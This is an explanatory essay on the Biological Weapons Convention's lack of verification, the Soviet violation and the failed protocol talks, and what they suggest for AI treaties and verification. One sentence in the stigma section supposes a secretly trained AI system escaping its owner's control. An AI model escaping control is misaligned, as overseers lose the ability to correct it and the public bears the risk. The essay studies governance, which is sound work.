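# Does the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of verification hold a lesson for AI agreements?

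## What happened to the Biological Weapons Convention, and what lessons are drawn from it for AI?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is a treaty banning biological and toxin weapons, which use germs or poisons made by living things to cause harm. It opened for signature in April 1972, came into force in March 1975, and was the first multilateral treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. By 2024 it had 187 member states. It has no verification system, such as agreed inspections and monitoring, for checking that members comply. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly violated it for most of two decades.

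People who work on AI governance have recently returned to this history. Many of them want international agreements on the most dangerous kinds or uses of AI, which would have to bind rivals that do not trust each other, above all the United States and China. The BWC is one of the few cases in which such rivals renounced an entire military technology, at least on paper.

### The terms of the treaty

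Article I bans germs and toxins according to their purpose. Parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire them in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", or to acquire any weapon built to deliver them. The article does not list forbidden germs or set permitted quantities. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, but growing it to fill bombs breaks the treaty. The article does not explicitly ban use in war, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited.

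The ban depends on the purpose of the work, which has kept it from going out of date. It covers a virus that someone designs with AI next year as well as it covers anthrax. But purpose is hard to see, which makes compliance hard to check. Biology is dual-use, meaning that it has both peaceful and harmful uses, and the two often involve the same equipment. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, points out that someone watching a laboratory cannot immediately tell legitimate research from a covert weapons programme.

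The treaty provides for consultation and complaints instead of verification. Under Article V, the parties agree to consult one another about any problem that comes up. Under Article VI, a state that suspects a breach may complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto and Russia has one now. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about US-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council declined to investigate.

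Since 1987 the parties have also exchanged yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures, on their laboratories, biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five security agreements for people designing AI agreements, says that states must submit these reports by 15 April each year. Fluegel calls them voluntary. Both descriptions are partly right, because the parties agreed on the reports at a review conference, held roughly every five years, but the treaty itself does not mention them and nobody audits them.

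The Implementation Support Unit, which collects the reports, was set up in 2006, and Wasil and colleagues put its full-time staff at three. By contrast, inspectors under the 1993 chemical weapons treaty routinely visit declared sites. They can also go to a suspect site at twelve hours' notice, and the host state has no right to refuse.

### The failed attempt to add verification

Governments spent ten years trying to add verification to the convention, beginning with an expert study. Zakaria and Naik (2025) note in *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* that the Third Review Conference set up a committee known as VEREX in 1991 with the purely technical task of identifying measures that might help verify the treaty. The experts examined 21 possible measures, including satellite surveillance and on-site inspection. They reported in 1993 that no single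 measure would be enough but that combinations could raise confidence in compliance.

After VEREX finished its work, a special conference of the parties in 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding addition to the treaty, the BWC protocol. The talks ran from 1995 to 2001 and got as far as a complete draft. The draft would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes and their most relevant laboratories and factories. A new organisation would have visited declared sites, and any party could have asked for an investigation of a suspected breach.

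In July 2001 the US ambassador to the talks, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not accept the draft, even with changes. The group worked by consensus, so the negotiation stopped. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), one of Richard Guthrie's reports on the treaty's meetings, ranks the negotiation as the most notable of several inconclusive attempts to strengthen the BWC.

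Wasil and colleagues write that the United States rejected a protocol proposed by VEREX. This confuses VEREX, a group of technical experts, with the separate body that negotiated the protocol. The error is small, but the distinction is useful for the AI debate because the experts gave verification a qualified endorsement, and the failure came eight years later, in a political negotiation.

The United States gave two reasons for its refusal. First, Mahley argued that a state determined to make weapons could still hide major work in "legitimately undeclared facilities", meaning sites that the draft did not require it to declare. Second, it said that visits would expose the commercial secrets of drug and biotechnology companies and the secrets of the American biodefence programme.

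These complaints conflict. Inspectors who could go anywhere, rather than only to a few declared buildings, would catch more cheats but also see more secrets. Perhaps no design could have met both complaints, or perhaps a tolerable balance existed and the Bush administration was not looking for it. In the same year, that administration abandoned the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and announced that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, so its verdict on the BWC protocol is rather weak evidence about what inspectors can do in biology.

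A long deadlock followed. In 2022 the parties set up a working group on strengthening the treaty, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. By the end of its August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). On verification, however, the draft offers only a further working group to discuss possible measures, and in August the United States was still raising questions about the words "legally-binding". The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". The sharpest remaining dispute may be over controls on the transfer of biological materials and know-how, which NTI's *Biological Risks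 Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out, rather than over verification. In a surprise announcement in September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Not much has come of it. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by the arms-control researcher Jean Pascal Zanders, describes a US event in Geneva in December 2025 at which the senior official present mentioned verification only in the last paragraph of his speech and did not connect it with AI. The latest follow-up listed in the August 2026 session programme, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, was a US-German lunchtime panel on AI tools for implementing the treaty.

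### Three lessons for AI

Writers on AI draw three lessons from the convention's history: that an AI agreement needs verification, that verifying one is impossible, and that rival powers can agree on a ban. These lessons cannot all hold in their strongest forms. If an agreement is worthless without verification, and verification is impossible, it hardly matters that rivals can sign one. The writers argue in ordinary prose, often in a sentence or two, so the numbered steps that follow are reconstructions.

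Wasil and colleagues are clear holders of the need for verification. They set the BWC beside the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, the US-Russian treaties on strategic nuclear arms, the chemical weapons inspectorate and a club of states that coordinates export controls. Verification comes first among their findings. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. The BWC gave its parties no formal means of checking on one another.
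2. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it, and defectors exposed the programme where the treaty's own procedures had not.
3. Agreements that provide for inspection, such as those on nuclear and chemical weapons, have been more effective because of it.
4. AI may have great strategic value, so states will be tempted to cheat on any limits.
5. Therefore an AI agreement without verification will be violated.

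Their own conclusion, that effective verification "will likely be a necessary foundation" for an AI agreement, is softer than step 5. The caution is warranted because step 2 describes only one violator. One very large breach proves that a state can break an uninspected ban and get away with it for years, but we would also need to know what the other parties did before concluding that states will break such a ban.

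Step 3 is also weaker than it looks, given the paper's own case studies. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, before the IAEA's inspectors had found it. Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, with its twelve-hour inspections. So inspectors do not reliably catch cheats first, or stop them. In Iran, they went in afterwards, established that the country had broken its obligations, and gave the Security Council grounds for sanctions. When Soviet scientists began to defect in 1989, the BWC had no inspectors to send. The ability to confirm violations seems a better argument for verification than the ability to detect them, and it holds even if defectors and spies expose most cheats.

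The impossibility of verification is the gloomier lesson, and in biology the thought is older than the treaty. When Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968, it said that verification was not technically possible at the time. Extended to AI, the argument would be:

1. In biology the same equipment and skills serve medicine and weapons, so looking at a site does not settle what it is for.
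2. Inspection searching enough to settle the matter would expose secrets that states and companies refuse to give up.
3. For these reasons the one full attempt to add verification to the BWC collapsed.
4. AI is dual-use in the same way.
5. Therefore states cannot verify an AI agreement well enough to be willing to make one.

This is more an interpretation of the history than a position anyone has stated, though many people hold parts of it. Fluegel reports that some BWC experts increasingly believe true verification may be impossible, and Zakaria and Naik say that nobody can verify all biological research. But they are writing about biology, and neither source concludes that an AI agreement is out of reach.

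James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, comes closest to holding this view. In CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), Lewis recalls that early efforts to control biological weapons even considered restrictions on breweries, because brewing equipment can produce weapons as well as beer. Lewis also cites the pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that the United States bombed in 1998 after misreading satellite images and soil samples. The plant was suspected of making an ingredient for nerve gas, a chemical weapon, so the example is an imperfect fit, but it does show how badly evidence gathered from a distance can mislead. Lewis concludes that useful AI agreements are a long way off, partly because of "the difficulties of verification". That stops short of calling verification impossible, and Lewis puts more weight on politics, arguing that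 Washington, Beijing and Moscow are not interested in negotiating.

The argument is weak where it moves from the claim that complete verification is impossible to the claim that adequate verification is impossible. Zakaria and Naik accept the first claim but still propose partial verification. They would combine the yearly reports with public-health data and open sources, add some visits, and grade each state's compliance on a scale instead of passing or failing it. Whether partial verification is enough depends on how much a state could gain from violations that the checks miss. With AI that gain might be very large, which supports the pessimists. But step 3 gives them less support than they need, because the protocol failed when a single government refused it, and that government's motives were mixed.

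Campaigners draw a more hopeful lesson, the possibility of a ban. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal launched in September 2025, asks governments to agree on things that AI must never do and nobody may use it for. Its organisers cite the BWC as proof that enemies can cooperate:

1. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union were Cold War enemies and deeply distrusted each other.
2. They nevertheless agreed to give up a whole class of weapons.
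3. Relations between today's AI powers are no worse than that.
4. Therefore rival powers can agree on red lines for AI.

The comparison depends on step 3, which the organisers don't state. A reader of their online announcement, drawing on a blog post about the treaty's history, questioned why they held it up as a success. The reader objected that the treaty had no verification, that the Soviet Union expanded its secret programme straight after signing, and that the United States had already given up its own biological weapons and did not much fear Soviet ones. The organisers answered that they knew about the problem and had included verification and enforcement in their text because of it. They thought an AI counterpart to the IAEA, able to inspect companies, would already help tremendously, and said they would see about adding a caveat.

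That reply makes the hopeful lesson depend on verification. If a ban like the BWC needs inspectors before anyone can rely on it, then the BWC shows only that rivals can *sign* a ban, and the evidence that they can keep one has to come from elsewhere, in this case from the nuclear inspectorate. The remark about Washington also weakens step 2, since a government that has already discarded a weapon gives up very little by promising not to have it.

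That last point is the basis of the military-value objection, which is a reason to doubt that a ban is possible. On this view, great powers gave up biological weapons because they had little use for them, but they have a great deal of use for AI. The norm against germ warfare, a shared standard of conduct, is a reason to doubt that verification is needed. Most states appear to have kept the ban although nobody was checking, and CBW Events credits the treaty with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. The objection to the claim that verification is impossible concerns hardware. Training the most capable AI models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips from very few suppliers, which gives inspectors something to count that inspectors never had with biology.

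## Did the ban on biological weapons hold without inspections?

The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention, but it was one member among many. The treaty has 189 members, according to Prior (2026) in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. The United States assesses that two of them run weapons programmes today and suspects two more. No army has spread disease on a large scale since the Second World War, and no government claims a right to. This restraint has held without inspectors. So the claim that an AI agreement without verification will be violated may be true only in the sense that some state will violate it, and a ban that one state in fifty breaks could still be well worth having.

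This version of the objection is a reconstruction. Many of its facts come from Cross and Carus (2025), who use them in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* to argue a different point, that new biotechnology is unlikely to set off an arms race. The objection also doesn't separate three things people could mean when they say the ban held: that states did not use biological weapons, did not run programmes to make them, or did not defend them in public. States have a good record of not using the weapons and a very good record of not defending them in public, but a rather bad record of not running programmes.

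### Use and public defence

Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War are the only known large-scale use of biological weapons. Later cases are small. Rhodesia and South Africa used biological agents against guerrillas, and assassins have killed individuals with toxins. Cross and Carus know of no use by anyone since the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States. *What do we really know about the history of biological weapons use?* (2015), a press summary of Carus's earlier review of the whole literature, reports that illicit use was more common than many people realise but had fairly limited effects.

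The treaty can't be the only reason for the absence of large-scale use since 1975, because there was none between 1945 and 1975 either, when states could still legally own the weapons. Small-scale use is easy to miss, and the public mostly learned of the covert cases from disclosures years later. But an attack like Japan's would be very hard to hide today, so the ban probably did hold for large-scale use.

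Governments have become much less willing to defend biological weapons in public. In 1938 the Soviet marshal Kliment Voroshilov announced that his country was "fully prepared" to answer gas and germ attacks in kind. According to Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016), the Kremlin thought this a gross indiscretion. Only Egypt and the United States have ever admitted to having biological weapons while their programmes were running.

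Governments now deny violations and accuse others instead. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* reports that when the United States repeated its charges in 2021, Russia's foreign ministry dismissed them as "information noise". In June 2026 the US director of national intelligence released material on American funding for more than 120 biological laboratories abroad, according to RFE/RL's *US Releases Taxpayer-Funded Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*. Maria Feshchuk's report for the Russian state outlet Vesti, *US intelligence documents confirm Kyiv's violation of the bioweapons convention* (2026), says a Russian general promptly declared that the material proved Ukraine had broken the BWC. His statement is an accusation rather than a finding, but it shows that the two governments are disputing who broke the rule, and neither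 argues for abolishing it.

Public loyalty of this kind is cheap, however. A government can denounce germ warfare and prepare for it at the same time.

### Secret programmes

The introduction to *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, an essay collection by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues, cites a study of the 44 countries suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915. Of these, 23 had or probably had a programme, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one. Most of the 23 had given up their programmes by the time they joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which counts in the treaty's favour, or at least suggests that states took joining seriously.

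The number of active biological weapons programmes has fallen, but the decline came late. Cross and Carus count seven programmes between the world wars and a peak of ten in the late 1970s, just after the treaty came into force. Not all ten were breaches, because China and North Korea, which both had programmes then according to American assessments, had not yet joined. The number has since dropped to two, or four if Iran and China are included.

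The Soviet programme began in 1928. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the treaty. Zilinskas dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. The enlarged programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, spread across three ministries and Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Published staff figures differ, and Cross and Carus say only that it employed tens of thousands of people. Most countries' programmes employed fewer than 100 people.

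The United States publicly accused Moscow of violations in January 1984 but had badly underestimated the scale of the Soviet programme. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how the programme's full size came out only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. By the first defection, the Soviet Union had been in breach for fourteen years.

Exposure didn't end the programme either. Britain and the United States confronted the Soviet government in March 1990, and their leaders and officials pressed it as many as fifteen times over the next year or so. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents prove that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992 and promised to abolish it, then left the same officers in charge. Russia agreed that September to open its military laboratories, but its negotiators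 dragged out the talks until they collapsed in 1996. Western aid programmes did get outsiders into many of the civilian sites, but three military laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. Defectors had revealed the programme, but nobody could certify that it had stopped, and it is still unknown when or whether it did.

Some people in the Soviet programme had reason to think that the Americans were cheating too. Former scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that the KGB had briefed them all that the United States still had an offensive programme, so the Soviet Union needed one. Some found this a crude appeal to patriotism. Zilinskas thinks that military planners may well have believed it, but that the heads of the intelligence services must have known better.

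After President Nixon ended the US biological weapons programme in November 1969, the FBI and the Army used a double agent until mid-1971 to encourage Moscow's mistaken belief that it was secretly continuing. Leitenberg, who interviewed Soviet officials and scientists, concludes that this foolish operation did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Zilinskas gives more weight to distrust, and also to the ambition of the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who wanted money for Soviet genetics and supposedly said of the party leadership, "offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

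If Leitenberg is right, inspections of American laboratories would have offered reassurance to people who did not need it. But Zilinskas notes that Soviet decision-makers could hardly dispute claims of a continuing American programme without contrary information. Regular inspections in the United States might have given doubters evidence against those claims. Their main use might have been to show that the United States was complying, although verification is usually discussed as a way to catch violations.

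Two smaller cases, Iraq and South Africa, differ in their legal status. Iraq signed the treaty in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, after losing the Gulf War, so it was not a full party while its programme ran. UN inspectors then went in with exceptional powers, but Iraq did not admit to an offensive programme until 1995. South Africa had been a party since 1975 when it started its programme in the early 1980s, so its breach was plainer. Cross and Carus attribute the end of both programmes largely to regime change. This explanation fits South Africa better than Iraq, where Saddam Hussein stayed in power until 2003.

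The U.S. State Department (2025) published findings on four parties to the treaty in its April 2025 compliance report. The table shows these findings alongside what each country has declared in its yearly reports under the treaty.

| Country | Joined | US finding | The country's own reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1975, as the Soviet Union | Has an offensive programme, in violation | "Nothing new to declare" on biodefence research |
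| North Korea | 1987 | Has an offensive programme, in violation | One empty report in 1990, none since |
| Iran | 1973 | Has not abandoned its intention to do offensive research; compliance in doubt | Two since 2011, both incomplete |
| China | 1984 | Past work raises concerns; no proof that it eliminated its old programme | Every year since 1989, without mentioning the old programme |

The finding on China is much weaker than the one on Russia, though people often list both in the same group of four countries. The State Department does believe China had an offensive programme until at least the late 1980s, which would mean it violated the convention for several years after joining.

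### Compliance that nobody measured

These are one government's accusations, and the list has changed for reasons that may have little to do with what laboratories were doing. In 2005 it named six countries, including Cuba and Syria, according to Arms Control Today. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019) shows that the report's 2018 edition covered only Russia under the BWC and the 2019 edition added other countries. It seems unlikely that several countries started biological weapons programs between the two editions. In *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, the Federation of American Scientists complained that one edition offered little evidence for its charges.

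The yearly reports do little to show whether parties are complying with the ban. More than 110 parties submitted one in 2024, out of 186 by the American count, so roughly two in five did not. The table also suggests that submitting reports is weak evidence of compliance. China has never missed a report, but none of its reports has mentioned the programme that the United States says it had.

Intelligence services have both overestimated biological weapons programmes and missed them. In the Second World War the Allies overrated Germany's programme and knew almost nothing about Japan's. Of the 44 countries in the historical study, 18 were probably wrongly suspected. Cross and Carus think that even now intelligence methods largely cannot detect covert programmes, especially small ones. They compare Taiwan's suspected biological programme, about which there are reports but no details, with its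 equally secret nuclear programme, about which a good deal is known.

All this weakens the claim that most states complied. We know only that most states have not been caught, and how strongly that suggests they complied depends on how likely outsiders were to catch them. Giordano (2025) writes in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* that "compliance confidence depends on visibility." If, as a purely hypothetical rate, outsiders eventually discovered one small programme in five, there would be about four undiscovered programmes for every one on record.

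It is still reasonable to believe that the great majority of parties complied. Over fifty years, regimes fall, scientists defect and officials write memoirs, so a dozen hidden programmes on anything like the Soviet scale would surely have leaked by now. Most parties also had little obvious reason to want such a programme, though this part of the argument rests on guesses about motives rather than on observation.

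### Did a taboo do the work?

Those guesses about motives create another problem for the objection, because a state that never wanted biological weapons looks exactly like one that wanted them but held back because of a norm. Only the second is evidence that a ban can restrain anyone.

Cross and Carus think that most states were of the first kind. In their view, the weapons' low usefulness "almost certainly outweighs" any taboo, meaning a norm so strong that people find breaking it abhorrent. They add that if the norm has weakened in recent years, as some fear, the number of programmes has not risen to match. This is an odd argument, because they also think small programmes are nearly undetectable, so a rise might have gone unnoticed.

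Michelle Bentley, a professor of international relations, defends the taboo against biological weapons in a chapter for Bertherat and colleagues. Her model of a taboo has three parts: disgust, stigmatization (people treat the thing as abnormal and reject it) and "fetishization" (they treat it as an exceptional danger). Disease strongly fits all three because it is invisible, invades the body and works against everything medicine is for.

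Bentley then argues by elimination that the taboo explains why states so rarely use biological weapons. Some analysts think the weapons are useless, but others think they are potent and fairly accessible, and Bentley argues that uselessness cannot explain the restraint if it is in doubt. Some documentary evidence also supports the taboo explanation. The American diplomat James Leonard said that the United States negotiated the treaty to "get a norm" on the books, and the treaty itself calls germ warfare "repugnant to the conscience of mankind".

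This argument rules out other explanations too quickly. A government might hold back because it fears retaliation or infecting its own troops, or because it already has nuclear weapons. Leonard's remark proves that Washington thought a norm would be useful, but not that the norm worked.

Bentley's better evidence is that governments pursuing these weapons go to extraordinary lengths to hide them. Cross and Carus largely agree, writing that the near-universal wish to hide programmes suggests that norms matter. Secrecy also slows the work. In another chapter of the collection, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies why weapons programmes fail, explains that secret work has to be split up and sealed off, while scientists need to talk to one another to make progress. Together, these points imply that the taboo can hinder even officials who feel no disgust, because it forces them to hide their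 programmes, which makes the programmes smaller and worse. None of these writers makes quite this argument, but it would help explain why so many programmes never produced an effective weapon.

The taboo against biological weapons did not stop the Soviet Union from secretly building a huge programme. A taboo that makes the consequences of cheating worse will deter states that were only mildly interested in the weapons, but it will do much less to deter a superpower willing to accept those consequences.

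### Could AI acquire a stigma?

The norm against using disease as a weapon was decades old when the BWC opened for signature. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of biological weapons but let states keep making and storing them, as the course chapter *The Norm against Biological Weapons* explains. The BWC extended a prohibition that governments already accepted and that drew on a revulsion at disease that did not depend on diplomacy.

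An agreement to limit AI in general could not rely on a taboo as the BWC did. People use advanced AI at work and at home, and governments boast about their investments in it. On Bentley's model (which Bentley applies to weapons, not to AI), it has some of the fetishization, since many people regard it as an exceptional danger, but very little of the disgust or stigma.

Stigma looks more promising for narrower uses of AI. The existing taboo on plagues would cover an AI system built to design one. Most people already find it monstrous to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of that decision. Neither country gave up anything it is known to have wanted, but the Geneva Protocol also began with a promise about use. Bentley thinks governments can strengthen a stigma on purpose, and offers the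 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons as a model. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, which suggests the method is limited when the countries that matter most want to keep what is being stigmatized.

The biological norm is also a poor match for AI because it worked best against open use and worst against secret development, which is what many proposed AI agreements would most need to prevent. Training a dangerous model looks much like training a harmless one, and neither provokes the disgust that biological weapons do. The Soviet Union broke the BWC for years without fighting a biological war, so the other parties could survive not knowing. But if a single secretly trained AI system could give its owner a decisive advantage, or escape its owner's control, one violator might be enough to defeat the agreement's purpose, even if most countries complied.

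## Did states give up biological weapons because they had little use for them?

If the governments that signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 gave up nothing they wanted, we can learn little about AI from the treaty. The best test of this military-value objection is the United States, which scrapped its biological weapons before the treaty existed and later declassified much of the paperwork.

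### The American decision of 1969

The review began in April 1969, when the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for an immediate study of chemical and biological weapons, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a collection of declassified papers. Officials argued over the study until November, when a 51-page report went to the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and military policy. Nixon announced the result on 25 November and called the review the first thorough one of the subject at presidential level.

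The military case against biological weapons was that they take days to make anyone ill, so they cannot stop an attack already under way. Where they spread depends on the wind, and a contagious disease may infect the army that released it. The United States also had nuclear weapons, with which it could respond to a biological attack faster and more reliably. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted to keep some offensive capability, but Nixon overruled them.

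In public, Nixon warned that biological weapons "may produce global epidemics and impair the health of future generations". His speechwriter William Safire recalled in the memoir *Before the Fall* that in private Nixon saw no deterrent value in weapons the country would never use. Safire also recalled him saying "we'll nuke 'em" if anybody used germs on Americans.

Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 but kept chemical ones. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, which set out his decision, required officials to stop using the term "Chemical and Biological Warfare" and treat the two programmes separately. The United States promised not to use lethal chemical weapons first, but it kept a stockpile for retaliation. It also kept tear gas and herbicides, which its forces were using in Vietnam. Officials argued about which category toxins belonged in before Nixon renounced them in February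 1970.

This supports the objection, because in a single review the government gave up the weapons it didn't expect to use and kept the ones it did. Greater revulsion at disease might explain part of the difference, but poison gas carried a stigma too, and the Geneva Protocol had banned the use of both kinds of weapon.

However, a country can have little use for a weapon and still think it works. According to Cross and Carus, only the United States and the Soviet Union are known to have developed the means to spread biological agents on a large scale. In Statecraft's *How to ban biological weapons*, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who campaigned against the American programme, recalls visiting Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons centre. His hosts told him that anthrax would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs. A cheap substitute for nuclear weapons would mostly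 help countries that couldn't afford nuclear weapons, so Washington, which had little use for biological weapons itself, also had a good reason to want other countries banned from having them.

Nixon's private contempt for the biological weapons ban seems to be better evidence of what he thought about arms control than of what the weapons were worth. The historian Francis Gavin quotes him complaining to Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, during the bombing of Cambodia that the administration was winning praise "for all the wrong things". He listed both germs and SALT, the talks with Moscow on limiting nuclear missiles, and said of SALT, "I just couldn't care less about it." Yet those missiles were among the most valuable weapons he had, and in 1972 he signed an agreement limiting them.

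### Who wanted biological weapons, and why

The objection holds in general only if other governments reasoned roughly as Nixon's did, and most of them left no records that we can read. Cross and Carus try to infer their reasoning from what is known of past programmes. They think three things shape a government's decision: how useful the weapons look, how hard scientists and institutions push for them, and what threats the government perceives at home and abroad. They think usefulness matters most, more than the taboo as well, and that states are quite happy to outlaw weapons that seem useless or nearly so, especially if signing brings diplomatic credit. France and Britain, like the United States, gave up biological weapons and relied on nuclear weapons. A secret arsenal also doesn't bring prestige or deter anyone.

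Their main evidence that the weapons are useless is that hardly anyone has used them. That isn't enough by itself, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and no government concludes from this that nuclear weapons are useless.

Their account of how programmes started is more persuasive. Influential scientists such as Frederick Banting in Canada and George Merck in the United States pressed for biological weapons with only a vague idea of how an army would use them. Some programmes began before their backers had found a military purpose for them. American officials used poorly sourced reports of German germ weapons to justify a programme that leading scientific advisers already favoured.

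Most programmes since the Second World War have belonged to intelligence and security services, which were interested in assassination. Cross and Carus treat this as the exception to their rule, because a government can more easily deny a killing that looks like an illness. The objection therefore means that biological weapons are of little use to armies. Secret services have always had a small demand for them, which the treaty has not removed.

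### Amodei's case for a narrow treaty

Dario Amodei gives the contrast with AI great weight in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published in January 2026. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI models. A halt to AI development would badly damage Anthropic's business, and the controls on chip exports that he recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors. He may still be right that a halt is unrealistic, but these interests are relevant to how much weight his view deserves.

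His argument is spread over several parts of a long essay. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. Governments have agreed to ban biological weapons.
2. They could afford to, because the weapons were horrifying but did not decide wars.
3. AI has enormous economic and military value.
4. Nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a halt, so if the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going.
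5. Therefore an agreement to stop AI, or even to slow it substantially, is unrealistic.
6. But even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks, so the world has some chance of agreeing to restrain AI's use in making biological weapons.

Step 2 is a reconstruction. The essay mentions the biological weapons treaties only as a precedent for step 6, and something like step 2 is needed to explain why the precedent doesn't extend to AI in general.

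On step 3, Amodei puts the money to be made from AI at "literally trillions of dollars per year" and suggests that very powerful AI could raise economic growth to between 10 and 20 per cent a year. These are predictions by someone whose company, Anthropic, sells AI, but investors and governments plainly believe that the stakes are large. He also imagines vast swarms of armed drones controlled by AI, and writes that a country without comparable AI would be outsmarted at every turn, as in "a war between humans and mice". Anthropic already supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies.

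The biggest difference from 1969 is that powerful AI may have no substitute. Nixon could give up biological weapons because nuclear weapons served the same purpose better. Amodei thinks that only comparably powerful AI can defend a country against powerful AI, and he isn't confident that nuclear deterrence would still work. An AI system might find a way to track nuclear submarines, for example, or to disable the satellites that detect launches. If he is right, a government that gives up the most powerful AI has no reliable alternative for its defense.

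The narrow treaty in step 6 would cost far less. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that detect and block a model's answers about making biological weapons. For some of its models, they account for nearly 5 per cent of the total cost of answering users. That is a real expense, and Amodei worries that companies will drop such safeguards to undercut one another, but it is tiny next to the cost of a halt. The governments would also be denying a weapon to terrorists, whom they all fear, rather than giving up an advantage over one another. The United States had a similar interest in keeping cheap anthrax away from other countries.

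The BWC was easy to accept partly because it bans only hostile purposes, so states that joined kept their vaccine plants, drug companies and breweries. A narrow AI treaty would also have this advantage. A general halt to AI would be closer to a ban on biotechnology, which nobody proposed in 1972.

James Lewis argues in an article for CEPA that "AI is not a weapon." It can improve existing weapons and perhaps create new ones, so he would amend the agreements that already cover those weapons. On this view, the world may never need a treaty specifically about AI, and comparing AI with germ weapons means comparing a general technology with one harmful use of biology.

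This correction is useful but limited. If one general-purpose model can break into computer networks, plan a military campaign and design better drones, its owner has gained military power before building any weapon. A treaty that banned only hostile purposes would not reduce that power.

Lewis is also less hopeful than Amodei about the narrow treaty. One version would be a joint pledge by the presidents of China, Russia and the United States not to use AI to develop advanced biological weapons. Lewis thinks this is unlikely for now, because Beijing and Moscow are preoccupied and Washington would rather talk about trade. So governments may not care enough to negotiate an agreement even when they would have to give up very little.

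Some of the history in Lewis's article is wrong. Lewis says nobody has used a biological weapon except "in a salad bar and a subway car". Members of a religious group in Oregon did contaminate several salad bars with salmonella in 1984, but the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995 used sarin, a chemical. Lewis also leaves out Japan's attacks on China and the anthrax letters of 2001. The article calls biological weapons easy to make, but the same cult tried to produce anthrax and Ebola and failed, as Amodei notes, and most state programmes never had an effective weapon, according to Cross and Carus. These corrections don't weaken Lewis's claim that germs are unattractive to armies, because a weapon that is hard to make as well as hard to aim is even less appealing.

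### Why did the Soviet Union build so many?

The Soviet Union is the obvious problem for the view that biological weapons had little value. It had a huge nuclear arsenal, so it should have reasoned as Nixon did, but it expanded its biological weapons programme to a size no other country has approached.

Cross and Carus call the Soviet programme an anomaly. They attribute it mainly to internal politics, bureaucracy and a sense of threat, and point out that evidence of a Soviet doctrine for using germs in battle is very thin. Tens of thousands of people may have spent decades making weapons that no general had a clear plan for. Ken Alibek, a former senior scientist in the programme, described a more definite role for the weapons. He distinguished nuclear weapons, which destroy things as well as people, from germs, which cause mass casualties. An army with one might therefore still want the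 other.

Neither explanation is encouraging for an AI ban. If Soviet commanders valued the weapons, the BWC required a real sacrifice from one superpower, and that superpower cheated. If they didn't, ambitious scientists and officials kept a vast illegal programme going without much military demand. AI has far more powerful supporters than Soviet microbiology had, and they can point to profits and military uses.

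This gives the military-value objection a second consequence, which helps the people it was meant to answer. A simple piece of arithmetic, reconstructed here from the general logic of deterrence, shows why. Suppose that a government will cheat on an agreement if

$$V > p \times C,$$

where *V* is what it gains by cheating, *p* is the chance that others catch it, and *C* is what it loses if they do. With no inspectors, the Soviet leadership could reasonably think that *p* was small, so even a modest *V* was enough. If *V* is much larger for AI, then *p* or *C* has to be much larger too. The low value of germs thus makes the BWC poor evidence that rivals can agree to ban AI, but it makes the Soviet violation better evidence that they would need to verify any ban they did agree.

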